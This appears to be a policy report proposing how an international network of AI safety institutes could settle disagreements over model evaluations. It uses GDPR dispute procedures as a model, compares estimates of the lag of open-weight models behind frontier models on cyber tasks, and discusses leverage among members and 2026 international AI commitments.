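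The European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR counted about 2,400 cross-border cases and about 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023. Authorities had raised nearly 300 objections, sometimes several against the same draft. The EDPB had issued about 190 opinions and settled nine disputes by binding decision under Article 65, or about one for every 170 drafts.

Eight of the nine disputes concerned Irish drafts. The other concerned a French draft against the hotel group Accor, whose fine rose from €100,000 to €600,000 after Poland's regulator objected. The table shows four of the Irish cases.

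| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Draft sent | EDPB decision | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach | About €135,000–275,000 | May 2020 | November 2020 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, privacy information | €30–50 million | December 2020 | July 2021 | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising | €28–36 million | October 2021 | December 2022 | €210 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | None | July 2022 | April 2023 | €1.2 billion |

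In December 2018, the Irish regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Eight other authorities objected to parts of the regulator's draft decision. The EDPB found further infringements and told the regulator to reconsider the fine, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026).

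The fine rose mainly because the EDPB read the law differently from Ireland, which had counted only the most serious of several infringements when setting the amount. The EDPB held that all of them should count. It also held that regulators should consider the whole Facebook group's turnover when deciding how large a fine must be to deter the company, not only when calculating the legal maximum. Finally, it added a breach of the GDPR's general principle of transparency, which accounted for €90 million of the €225 million.

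The dispute over Meta's transfers to the United States was about the penalty. Ireland had already concluded that the transfers were unlawful and proposed to suspend them, but it thought that also fining Meta would be disproportionate. Authorities in Austria, France, Germany and Spain objected. The EDPB told Ireland to impose a fine, with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, and to order Meta to stop unlawfully storing the data in the United States. In July 2023, before the orders on transfers and storage took effect, the EU approved a new legal framework for transatlantic transfers, so only the fine had a lasting effect.

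The fines went up in all these cases. This may partly reflect the definition of an objection, which requires evidence of a risk to people's rights. An authority that thinks a draft decision is too harsh would struggle to show such a risk. If the Network borrows the idea of a reasoned objection, it should let institutes object that a test overstates a danger as well as that it understates one.

### Criticism of the procedure and the courts' answers

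The EDPB has voted fairly quickly, and most of the delay comes beforehand. Ireland referred the WhatsApp dispute in June 2021, and the EDPB decided it on 28 July. By then the case was two and a half years old, and the authorities had spent more than four months of that time negotiating after the objections. The GDPR sets no deadline for referral, so a lead authority can continue negotiating indefinitely. People who complained about Facebook's advertising in May 2018 waited until the end of 2022 for a final decision.

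The procedure is also opaque. The EDPB may publish a binding decision only after the national authority has notified the company of its own final decision. After noyb, the Austrian campaign group behind the Facebook complaint, published the draft decision, the Irish regulator told it in November 2021 to sign a confidentiality agreement if it wanted to stay involved. Regulators reply that officials negotiate more frankly in private and that a company shouldn't have to answer a provisional accusation in the newspapers. That is a reasonable case for keeping a draft secret for some weeks, but it is less convincing when the negotiation lasts a year.

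The parties' rights to a hearing are weak because the body that decides the dispute doesn't normally hear them. WhatsApp, for example, commented on the objections in writing through the Irish regulator and did not appear before the EDPB. People who complain usually have less access to the file than the company does. The EU's new procedural regulation should improve both sides' rights from 2027.

Two court rulings have since clarified the limits of the EDPB's powers and who can challenge its decisions. The first concerned the December 2022 decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The EDPB had told the Irish regulator to investigate further, including whether the services used sensitive data such as health information, and to prepare new draft decisions. The regulator asked the EU's General Court to annul this instruction, arguing that it required an "open-ended and speculative" investigation.

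In *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court of the European Union dismissed the challenge. It accepted that an objection can concern a gap in the lead authority's analysis. Otherwise a lead authority could avoid disagreement about an issue by never investigating it, as other authorities accused Ireland of doing in the Twitter case. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* notes that the ruling could matter to any company under investigation by a lead authority, because other authorities can now have the investigation's scope widened. The ruling may also lengthen inquiries that were already slow.

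The other ruling concerned WhatsApp's request to annul the EDPB's 2021 decision. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear the case because it considered the decision only an intermediate step, and WhatsApp could challenge the final Irish decision in a national court. The Court of Justice overturned this on 10 February 2026. It held that the decision directly affected WhatsApp, because it was the EDPB's final position and left the Irish regulator no discretion over the result. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the GDPR.

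This answers part of the complaint about hearings, since a company can now put its case to an EU judge. But WhatsApp needed more than four years to establish that it could sue. Companies in this position will probably bring two cases at once, one in Luxembourg against the EDPB's decision and one at home against the national decision. Under older EU case law, a company that clearly could have challenged an EU decision directly but did not may lose the chance to question it later in a national court.

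### Why estimates of the open-model gap differ

Evaluators already disagree publicly about AI models, for example over how far open models trail closed ones. Defenders can use that gap to estimate how long they have before a capability that only a few companies control becomes available to everybody. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it.

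AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between open and frontier models at 4 to 7 months. CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about 8 months, while DeepSeek's own results showed a lag of about two months. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that open models trail by 4 months on average in general capability and by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

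Each evaluator estimated the gap indirectly, by finding an older closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. The estimate therefore depends on the tasks and models the evaluator chose.

| Evaluator | Open model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
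| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |

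AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran them on the simulated network The Last Ones, under the same limits as Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the network. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or long-term planning. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did little to optimise its setup for them.

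CAISI's 8-month figure comes from testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with each field weighted equally. Its statistical method, which comes from school examinations, estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. An extra 200 points triples the odds of success, so a 50% chance becomes 75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. CAISI included non-public tests, on which a developer could not have trained its model, and committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report.

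The institutes' results are closer when both test the same model on the same kind of task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks. Across all fields, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6. The institutes therefore agree fairly well about GLM-5.2, but a minister who saw only "4 to 7 months" and "8 months" would have asked them to settle a dispute.

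Epoch AI's cyber figure concerns a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses a different set of tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, where the closed frontier stood in early 2026. Part of the longer gap could come from jumps in the closed models' capability. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. If open models take longer to match those jumps, the gap will widen even while they improve.

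### GLM-5.3's score of 0.61 or 8.34

Japan's AI safety institute found a more serious discrepancy in its own results on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model writes code to exploit each flaw, and a grading tool runs the code. Scores range from 0 to 16. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 and its predecessor GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80.

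The staff had expected the newer model to do better, so they read the logs. On 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool, so it scored zero regardless of the code it wrote. They changed three settings that control how the test software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, which reversed the ranking. Because the staff changed all three settings at once, they don't know how much each mattered.

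The institute caught the error because the result was surprising. A faulty result that fitted expectations might have gone into a report unchecked. On 2 October the institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing ability had spread only to a limited extent among open models, and the first GLM-5.3 score would have supported that. After the correction, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none.

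CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark was about 9.8, but CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese institute made only one. A model that succeeds at a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The published scores for GLM-5.2 vary too. The Japanese institute's two runs scored the equivalent of 17.5% and 21% of the maximum. The score was 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 and 24% in a joint British and American test reported later that month.

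That joint test offers a better model for avoiding disputes. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. The two institutes published one set of results and one list of caveats. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes warned that their estimate of its overall cyber capability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark.

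### A worked disagreement

Suppose institutes A and B run the same 50 cyber tasks on the same released model. A reports that the model solved 31, and B reports 20. Because the tasks are the same, the institutes can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing the overall scores of 62% and 40%.

| | First runs | Rerun with shared settings |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 18 | 24 |
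| Solved only in A's run | 13 | 4 |
| Solved only in B's run | 2 | 2 |
| Solved in neither run | 17 | 20 |
| A's total | 31 (62%) | 28 (56%) |
| B's total | 20 (40%) | 26 (52%) |
| Exact paired test | p ≈ 0.007 | p ≈ 0.69 |

The paired test ignores the 35 tasks on which the first runs agreed and looks at the other 15. If the two setups were equally good at bringing out the model's ability, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. Of the 32,768 ways 15 tosses can fall, 121 have two heads or fewer and another 121 have two tails or fewer, which together make up about 0.7%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the institutes should look for a difference in how they ran the test.

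They exchange settings and find two differences. A gave the model 10 million tokens per attempt and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. B gave it 2 million tokens and one attempt. They agree to rerun the test with 10 million tokens and one attempt each. A's count of solved tasks falls by three because it no longer keeps the best of three attempts, and B's rises by six because the model has more tokens to work with.

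The runs now disagree on only six tasks, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as four to two 69% of the time. The two setups may still differ, since the data from 50 tasks are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 6 points in B's favour to 14 in A's. But neither institute still has a reason to call the other's test faulty.

Country A's government asks developers for stronger safeguards when a model solves at least 50% of these tasks, and country B's does so at 60%. Both new scores, 56% and 52%, fall between the two thresholds, so A acts and B doesn't. Before the rerun, the governments would have agreed on what to do if they had both trusted the same report, because 62% is above both thresholds and 40% is below both. The faulty comparison had hidden their disagreement about risk.

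More testing would help a little. The margin of error around a score near 54% is about 14 points with 50 tasks and about 5 with 400, so a larger test could show whether the model's true score is below 60%. Testing cannot settle whether the threshold for action should be 50% or 60%, so the Network should not let B's officials delay that argument by requesting more tests.

### A ladder for the Network

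The Network could settle disputes about tests in four steps, each more demanding than the one before. An institute would first submit a written objection modelled on the GDPR's. The objection would have to identify the disputed finding, give evidence and explain how the conclusion would change. A difference between two scores that falls within their margins of error would not be grounds for an objection.

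| Step | What the institutes do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange settings | Swap settings, code and logs, and compare results task by task | Five working days |
| 2. Joint rerun | Rerun the same tasks with shared settings | Ten working days |
| 3. Technical panel | Three evaluators from outside the dispute examine the method | Fifteen working days |
| 4. Published reasons | Each side publishes its conclusion, its reasons and any dissent | Five working days |

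The first step takes little effort and would probably end most disputes. The Japanese institute found its error by reading logs, and so did the three teams that tested Llama in 2024. The institutes should also use the exchange to check whether they were answering the same question. AISI and CAISI could have resolved the apparent conflict between their figures of 5 and 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro by labelling one "short cyber tasks" and the other "five fields", without rerunning any tests.

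In the joint rerun, the institutes should also test with each other's original settings if they have the resources. If they change everything at once, they may get matching scores without learning what caused the gap, as happened in Japan. They should agree on the shared settings in writing before they see any new scores, so that neither can choose settings that favour its first report.

The panel would take only disputes that a rerun does not settle. These will mostly be about whether a method suits the question, such as whether an institute should count the best of three attempts. An attacker can try many times, so the best of three may be the right measure of what a determined attacker could achieve, while a single attempt better measures reliability. The panel could say which measure fits the claim in each report.

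Every EU national authority votes in the EDPB, including the lead authority and the objectors. That would work badly in a network of ten, where the parties and their closest allies could be half the voters. The Network should instead draw three panel members from a standing list of specialists, excluding staff of the institutes in dispute. At least one should come from a university or independent laboratory, and at least one should normally use software other than Inspect, so that the panel doesn't repeat errors caused by bugs in the institutes' software.

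The developer should get the panel's draft and two working days to point out factual errors. The panel would publish the developer's comments with its findings, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details. Unlike WhatsApp, the developer would be heard by the people who decide, but it could not delay the result.

Either institute should be able to move to the next step when time runs out, without the other's consent. This would avoid the gap in the GDPR that let authorities negotiate for months before a referral. If the panel members can't agree by their deadline, they should publish the majority and minority views. The EDPB needs a single answer because a company can't obey two contradictory orders, but the Network issues no orders, so it doesn't need one.

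In the hypothetical case, A and B would exchange settings in the first week and finish the rerun in the third. They would no longer disagree about the method, so they would skip the panel and publish a joint statement of the two scores in the fourth week. Each government would then explain its threshold separately. This would take at most 20 working days, compared with 35 (seven weeks) for the full ladder. If a danger is urgent, an institute should warn its government on the first day and say that another institute disputes the result.

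If an institute still refused to share its logs, the other could publish its objection and note that it had received no reply. For an open model, refusal would achieve little because a third institute could run the test itself. For an unreleased closed model, if the only institute with access refused, the others could not check the result. The EDPB could order Ireland to investigate further, and the General Court upheld that order, but the Network will have to get an equivalent power through developers' access agreements.

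### Questions the Network should never decide

The panel should rule only on whether a test measured what it was reported to measure. Release decisions stay with governments, which answer for them to their own voters and courts. The panel should not choose between the 50% and 60% thresholds or declare a model "safe", because calling a model safe implicitly sets a threshold.

Legal compliance is also for others to judge. If the EU AI Office thinks a developer has broken the AI Act, the developer can go to the Court of Justice, and a contrary statement from the Network would only cause confusion. The panel can report a grading error in the test behind the accusation, which a court might find useful.

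The members should also keep claims about national security and motives out of the dispute process. An institute that withholds a transcript for security reasons may be right to do so or may be hiding a weak test, and evaluators without access to the intelligence can't tell which. The panel can record that it did not see the transcript and mark the finding as unchecked. If a government rejects a sound result because it dislikes the commercial consequences, the panel should publish what it found about the test and leave accusations of bad faith to diplomats and journalists.

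## Keeping unequal members in a voluntary network

A common test method or a dispute panel is useful to the Network only while its members keep taking part. Federal systems can fine a reluctant member, withhold money from it or shut its goods out of a common market. The Network can do none of these things, so it relies on the goodwill of members that differ greatly in money, staff and access to models.

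### Fines, conditional money and market access

When an EU country breaks EU law, the Commission first writes to its government, then sends a formal opinion with a deadline, and finally takes the case to the Court of Justice. If the country ignores the judgment, the Commission can ask the Court to impose a lump-sum fine, a daily penalty or both. Governments usually comply sooner, and the Commission says more than 90% of cases end before they reach the Court.

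Poland held out for longer. In July 2021 the Court ordered it to suspend a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. The government left the chamber in place, and in October the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day while the main case continued. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds it was owed. In February 2025 the General Court upheld deductions of about €320 million.

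Poland replaced the chamber in July 2022, though the reform was only partial, and the Court later halved the penalty. The fines probably weren't decisive, because the Commission was also withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, roughly a hundred times as much, and had made abolishing the chamber a condition for releasing it.

In the United States, Congress often attaches conditions to federal money. In 1984 it told states to raise their drinking age to 21 or lose 5% of their federal highway funds. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

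The Supreme Court limits the conditions Congress can attach to federal funding for states. Congress must state them clearly, they must relate to the purpose of the money, and the threat of losing funds must not be so heavy that states have no real choice. *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned a law that threatened states with the loss of all their funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, unless they expanded it. That money made up more than 10% of a typical state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The Court let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing funds. Ten states had not expanded Medicaid by 2025.

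In Executive Order 14365, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband programme, the money left over after they had paid for building networks. The threat is probably too small to count as coercion, since California's whole allocation, about $1.9 billion, is less than 1% of what the state spends in a year. But states had no clear warning of the condition, because Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the programme in 2021, and rural broadband has little to do with reporting on frontier models.

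The president may also not be able to set the condition alone, because the power to spend belongs to Congress. In 2018 a federal appeals court stopped Trump from withholding grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised it. Baker Botts makes a similar distinction about the order's litigation task force, which seeks uniformity through the executive branch, whereas Congress created it for airlines by statute. The threat did not stop New York from enacting its frontier law later that month, or Illinois from enacting a stricter one the following July.

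Losing a market can hurt a member too. In March 1996, after British scientists linked mad cow disease to a fatal human illness, the EU banned all exports of British beef. John Major's government retaliated by blocking EU measures that needed unanimity, stopping dozens in about a month. It got only a plan to lift the ban in stages if Britain slaughtered more cattle. Exports resumed in 1999 under strict rules, and the EU lifted the last restrictions in 2006.

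Britain accepted those terms because its farmers needed the buyers. No government in the Network would lose a comparable sum by skipping a joint test. The EU can restrict a frontier model on its market, but that pressures the developer directly and its government only indirectly.

### Equal seats and unequal staff

Each country has one vote in the European Data Protection Board, but the national authorities have very unequal resources. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, found in 2020 that half of the authorities had budgets of €5 million or less. By 2024 Ireland's regulator had about €28 million and 250 staff, while Malta's had fewer than 20 staff. The GDPR requires each country to give its authority the resources it needs but sets no minimum.

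Malta's data protection regulator has the same four weeks as Germany's to object to a long draft decision from Ireland, with far fewer people to read it. Three of the four authorities whose objections led to Meta's €1.2 billion fine were from large countries. A small country can still have influence if it pays for a capable office, as Norway's campaign against Meta showed.

Governments publish the resources of their AI institutes on different bases, so the figures give only a rough ranking.

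| Member | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About $80 million a year | AISI's budget |
| United States | $10 million a year | CAISI's allocation |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | The institute's founding budget |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Money announced to set up the institute |
| South Korea | About 30 staff | Planned size when it opened in 2024 |
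| EU | More than 125 staff in 2025 | The whole AI Office, including staff who don't test models |

The first two figures come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. According to that report, the American allocation is about one-eighth of the British budget. Canada's founding budget is about US$7 million a year, so the American institute is much closer in budget to Canada's than to Britain's. The gap between the American and British institutes will probably grow, because the latest British Budget added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

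The American institute, CAISI, is also unsettled. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In April a new director lasted only days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent body now runs it as acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could tone down its findings to suit the industry, while supporters think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

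ABC News also carried the AP's finding that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking about the halt in August. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month, has since become public, but other members can't plan around an institute whose reports may stop without explanation.

### What each member can offer or withhold

| Members | What they can offer | What they can withhold | Main weakness |
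|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early access to most leading models; NIST's work on standards | That access, and CAISI's staff | A small, unsettled institute |
| United Kingdom | A large testing team, simulated networks and software | Unpublished tests and expert staff | No legal power over developers |
| EU | Legal power to demand access to models on its market, backed by fines | Confidential information it collects | Little reach over unreleased models |
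| France, Canada, Japan and South Korea | Evaluators, language skills and some developers of their own | Help with those developers | Little early access to American models |
| Singapore, Australia and Kenya | Regional languages and knowledge of local misuse; Singapore's experience of leading joint tests | That knowledge, and the Network's claim to represent several regions | Dependence on others for access |

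The United States has the most leverage because it can deny other governments access to unreleased models, as it did to Britain for part of September 2026. But shutting Britain out also hurts the United States, because AISI finds faults in American models at British expense, and CAISI could not replace that work on an eighth of AISI's budget. This may be one reason the White House gave way after private lobbying, although nobody has published its reasoning.

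The EU's leverage is mostly over companies, which could refuse to give AISI access to a model but can't refuse the AI Office if the model is on the European market. A developer can still keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. The AI Office also can't use its legal powers to collect information for the Network, because the AI Act restricts what it may share.

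The smaller members depend less on the larger ones when a developer publishes a model's weights. Kenya's institute can download such a model and test how well it writes fraudulent messages in Swahili without asking any government. It would still need computing power, and a small institute may struggle to afford enough to run the largest open models.

### New commitments in 2026, and who stayed out

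Governments tried several times in 2026 to go beyond voluntary technical work. On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement at the UN General Assembly, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would write standards, help check compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

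The statement did not bind its signatories, and other leaders could still endorse it. It was missing signatures from the governments that matter most for enforcing mandatory tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea was not a signatory either.

In November a different group signed the Paris Declaration. The table compares its signatories with those who signed the Call on its first day.

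| Network members | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, EU, Kenya, Singapore | Signed | Did not sign |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| South Korea, United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Eight of the ten members have signed something firmer than the Network's own documents, but only Canada has signed both. Canada had also been preparing for the Call. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered like-minded ministers three days beforehand, according to the Cabinet Office.

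The United Kingdom is planning its own agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he had presented Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

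- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help the Network's smaller members before any government signs anything. The announcement did not name any government that had joined.

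The G20 would suit the Compact in one respect, because it includes both the United States and China. It also includes eight of the Network's members, but Singapore is not a member and Kenya is represented only through the African Union. It works by consensus and its declarations do not bind anyone. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the US and China on board. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This puts Britain in a slightly awkward position, because for now Burnham is asking other countries to support independent checks that British law does not require.

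American policy leaves little room for a binding agreement. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on press pool reports. The Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

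If Trump meant robust regulation, he would object to strict rules of any origin. If the word was "globalist", he was objecting to rules from abroad, and the Compact would be a more obvious target than a law passed by Congress. Neither version rules out technical work on measurement. Washington also cooperates internationally where it sees an economic advantage. In June it expanded Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

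China belongs to neither the Network nor the two groups of signatories, but it has not rejected cooperation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

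Beijing is much less open to proposals that would also slow China down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said a formal agreement might be near impossible, but the two leaders could create political space by acknowledging the risks. So far the two governments have mostly done this bilaterally, outside the Network.

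### Staying technical or seeking binding powers

Those who want the Network to remain technical can point to the American position. A body that could give its members orders would probably lose the United States, and with it the best route to most frontier models. Even without any powers, the Network has produced useful work, including three joint tests and its first best-practice document. Measurement institutes have maintained a similar arrangement since 1999. A technical network might also find it easier one day to compare methods with Chinese laboratories, since nobody would first have to settle who regulates whom.

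The weakness of this position is that a government has to do almost nothing to keep its seat. The United States stayed in the Network but did not take part in the July 2025 joint test. If the members avoid every demand that might annoy one of them, all ten could stay in the Network while doing less and less together.

The first argument for binding commitments is that voluntary access can be withdrawn. AISI had one of the best testing teams in the world in September 2026, but a White House request was enough to shut it out. Voluntary promises also tend to include loopholes. The developers that signed the Paris Declaration agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", in the Dutch government's text. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).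 Test results also change a reluctant developer's behaviour more reliably if they reach a regulator that can issue fines.

A treaty among willing countries would not bind the developers that matter most. If Canada, Kenya and the EU promised each other that every frontier model would be tested before release, an American company could still show its unreleased model only to CAISI. Closer ties between institutes and regulators could even reduce the institutes' access to models. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the AI Act. It might be less willing to let AISI look for faults in an unfinished model if it expected the results to be passed to EU regulators.

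Much therefore depends on what the members promise about their own conduct, since they can't bind American developers. They could commit to sharing results on time and giving notice before they stop cooperating, and not all ten would need to agree. Five European governments began the Schengen system of open borders in 1985 outside the European Community, and the EU took it into its own law in 1999, with Britain and Ireland staying out. A few institutes could likewise start with a written agreement that others may join later, and Canada and the United Kingdom already have a partnership to build on.

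The Network should probably stay technical. Its published results can inform the EU AI Office and other regulators without formally requiring any institute to report to them. Washington might treat a smaller group as a rival bloc, so the group should invite CAISI from the start and avoid any rule that punishes Network members for not joining.

### Safeguards that need no court

An institute should have more than one way to get models. It can download open ones and pay for ordinary access to closed ones after their release, although the safeguards will usually be on. It can also seek agreements with developers outside the United States, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, and perhaps with Google DeepMind in London. These models can't replace an unreleased American one, but with them a refusal from Washington would interrupt only some of an institute's work, and its staff would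 keep their skills in the meantime.

Shared staff make cooperation harder to drop quickly. The British and Canadian governments say they will explore staff exchanges, and the Network could extend these to other members. A Kenyan evaluator might spend six months in London learning to run simulated cyberattacks, and a British colleague three months in Nairobi working on fraud. Governments would have to sort out security clearance first, so the exchanges might begin with work on released models.

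Tools need a similar arrangement. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can't take back copies of Inspect, because it published the software under an open licence. It says it also showed members its new Engineering Playbook at the Seoul meeting in July. But an institute could withdraw secret tests overnight, so at least two institutes should be able to run each important one. Giving all ten members a copy would make leaks more likely, so two or three is a sensible number.

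If each institute gave 1% of its budget to a joint fund, AISI would pay about $800,000, CAISI $100,000 and Canada's institute about $70,000. AISI would supply more than four-fifths of the money from those three, and the Network would depend even more heavily on one government. Contributions of staff time and test items would spread the burden better.

Written notice gives other members time to adjust. When the United States decided in January 2025 to leave the World Health Organization, it had to give a year's notice. This did not make it pay the roughly $260 million it owed in dues before leaving the following January, but the organisation used the year to cut its next two-year budget by about a fifth. A Network institute could promise 60 days' notice before it leaves, drops out of a joint test or stops sharing a type of result. The rule has to cover partial withdrawal because that is the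 kind the Network has seen. In a security emergency, an institute could stop at once and explain within five working days, as far as secrecy allowed.

Suppose an institute that runs the Network's register of tests gives notice on 1 March 2027. It would have until 30 April to hand over the register, finish or reassign its part of any joint test, and tell the others which confidential documents it still held. Its duty to protect those documents would continue after it left. Nobody could force it to do any of this, but the other members would know on 1 March that they needed a new host for the register.

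Some functions should keep working even if a member leaves without notice. The third joint test showed that this is possible by using an American version of a benchmark without American participation. The Network should keep its guidance, code and register in at least two countries. It should also store the version of any national document it relies on, such as the American draft behind its best-practice guide.

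The United Kingdom's departure would be at least as disruptive as the American one, because AISI coordinates the Network and wrote much of its software. A future British government might cut AISI's budget or give it a purely domestic job. The Network should therefore appoint a deputy coordinator from another region. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it helped lead all three joint tests. The deputy should have the membership list, the passwords and the authority to call a meeting.
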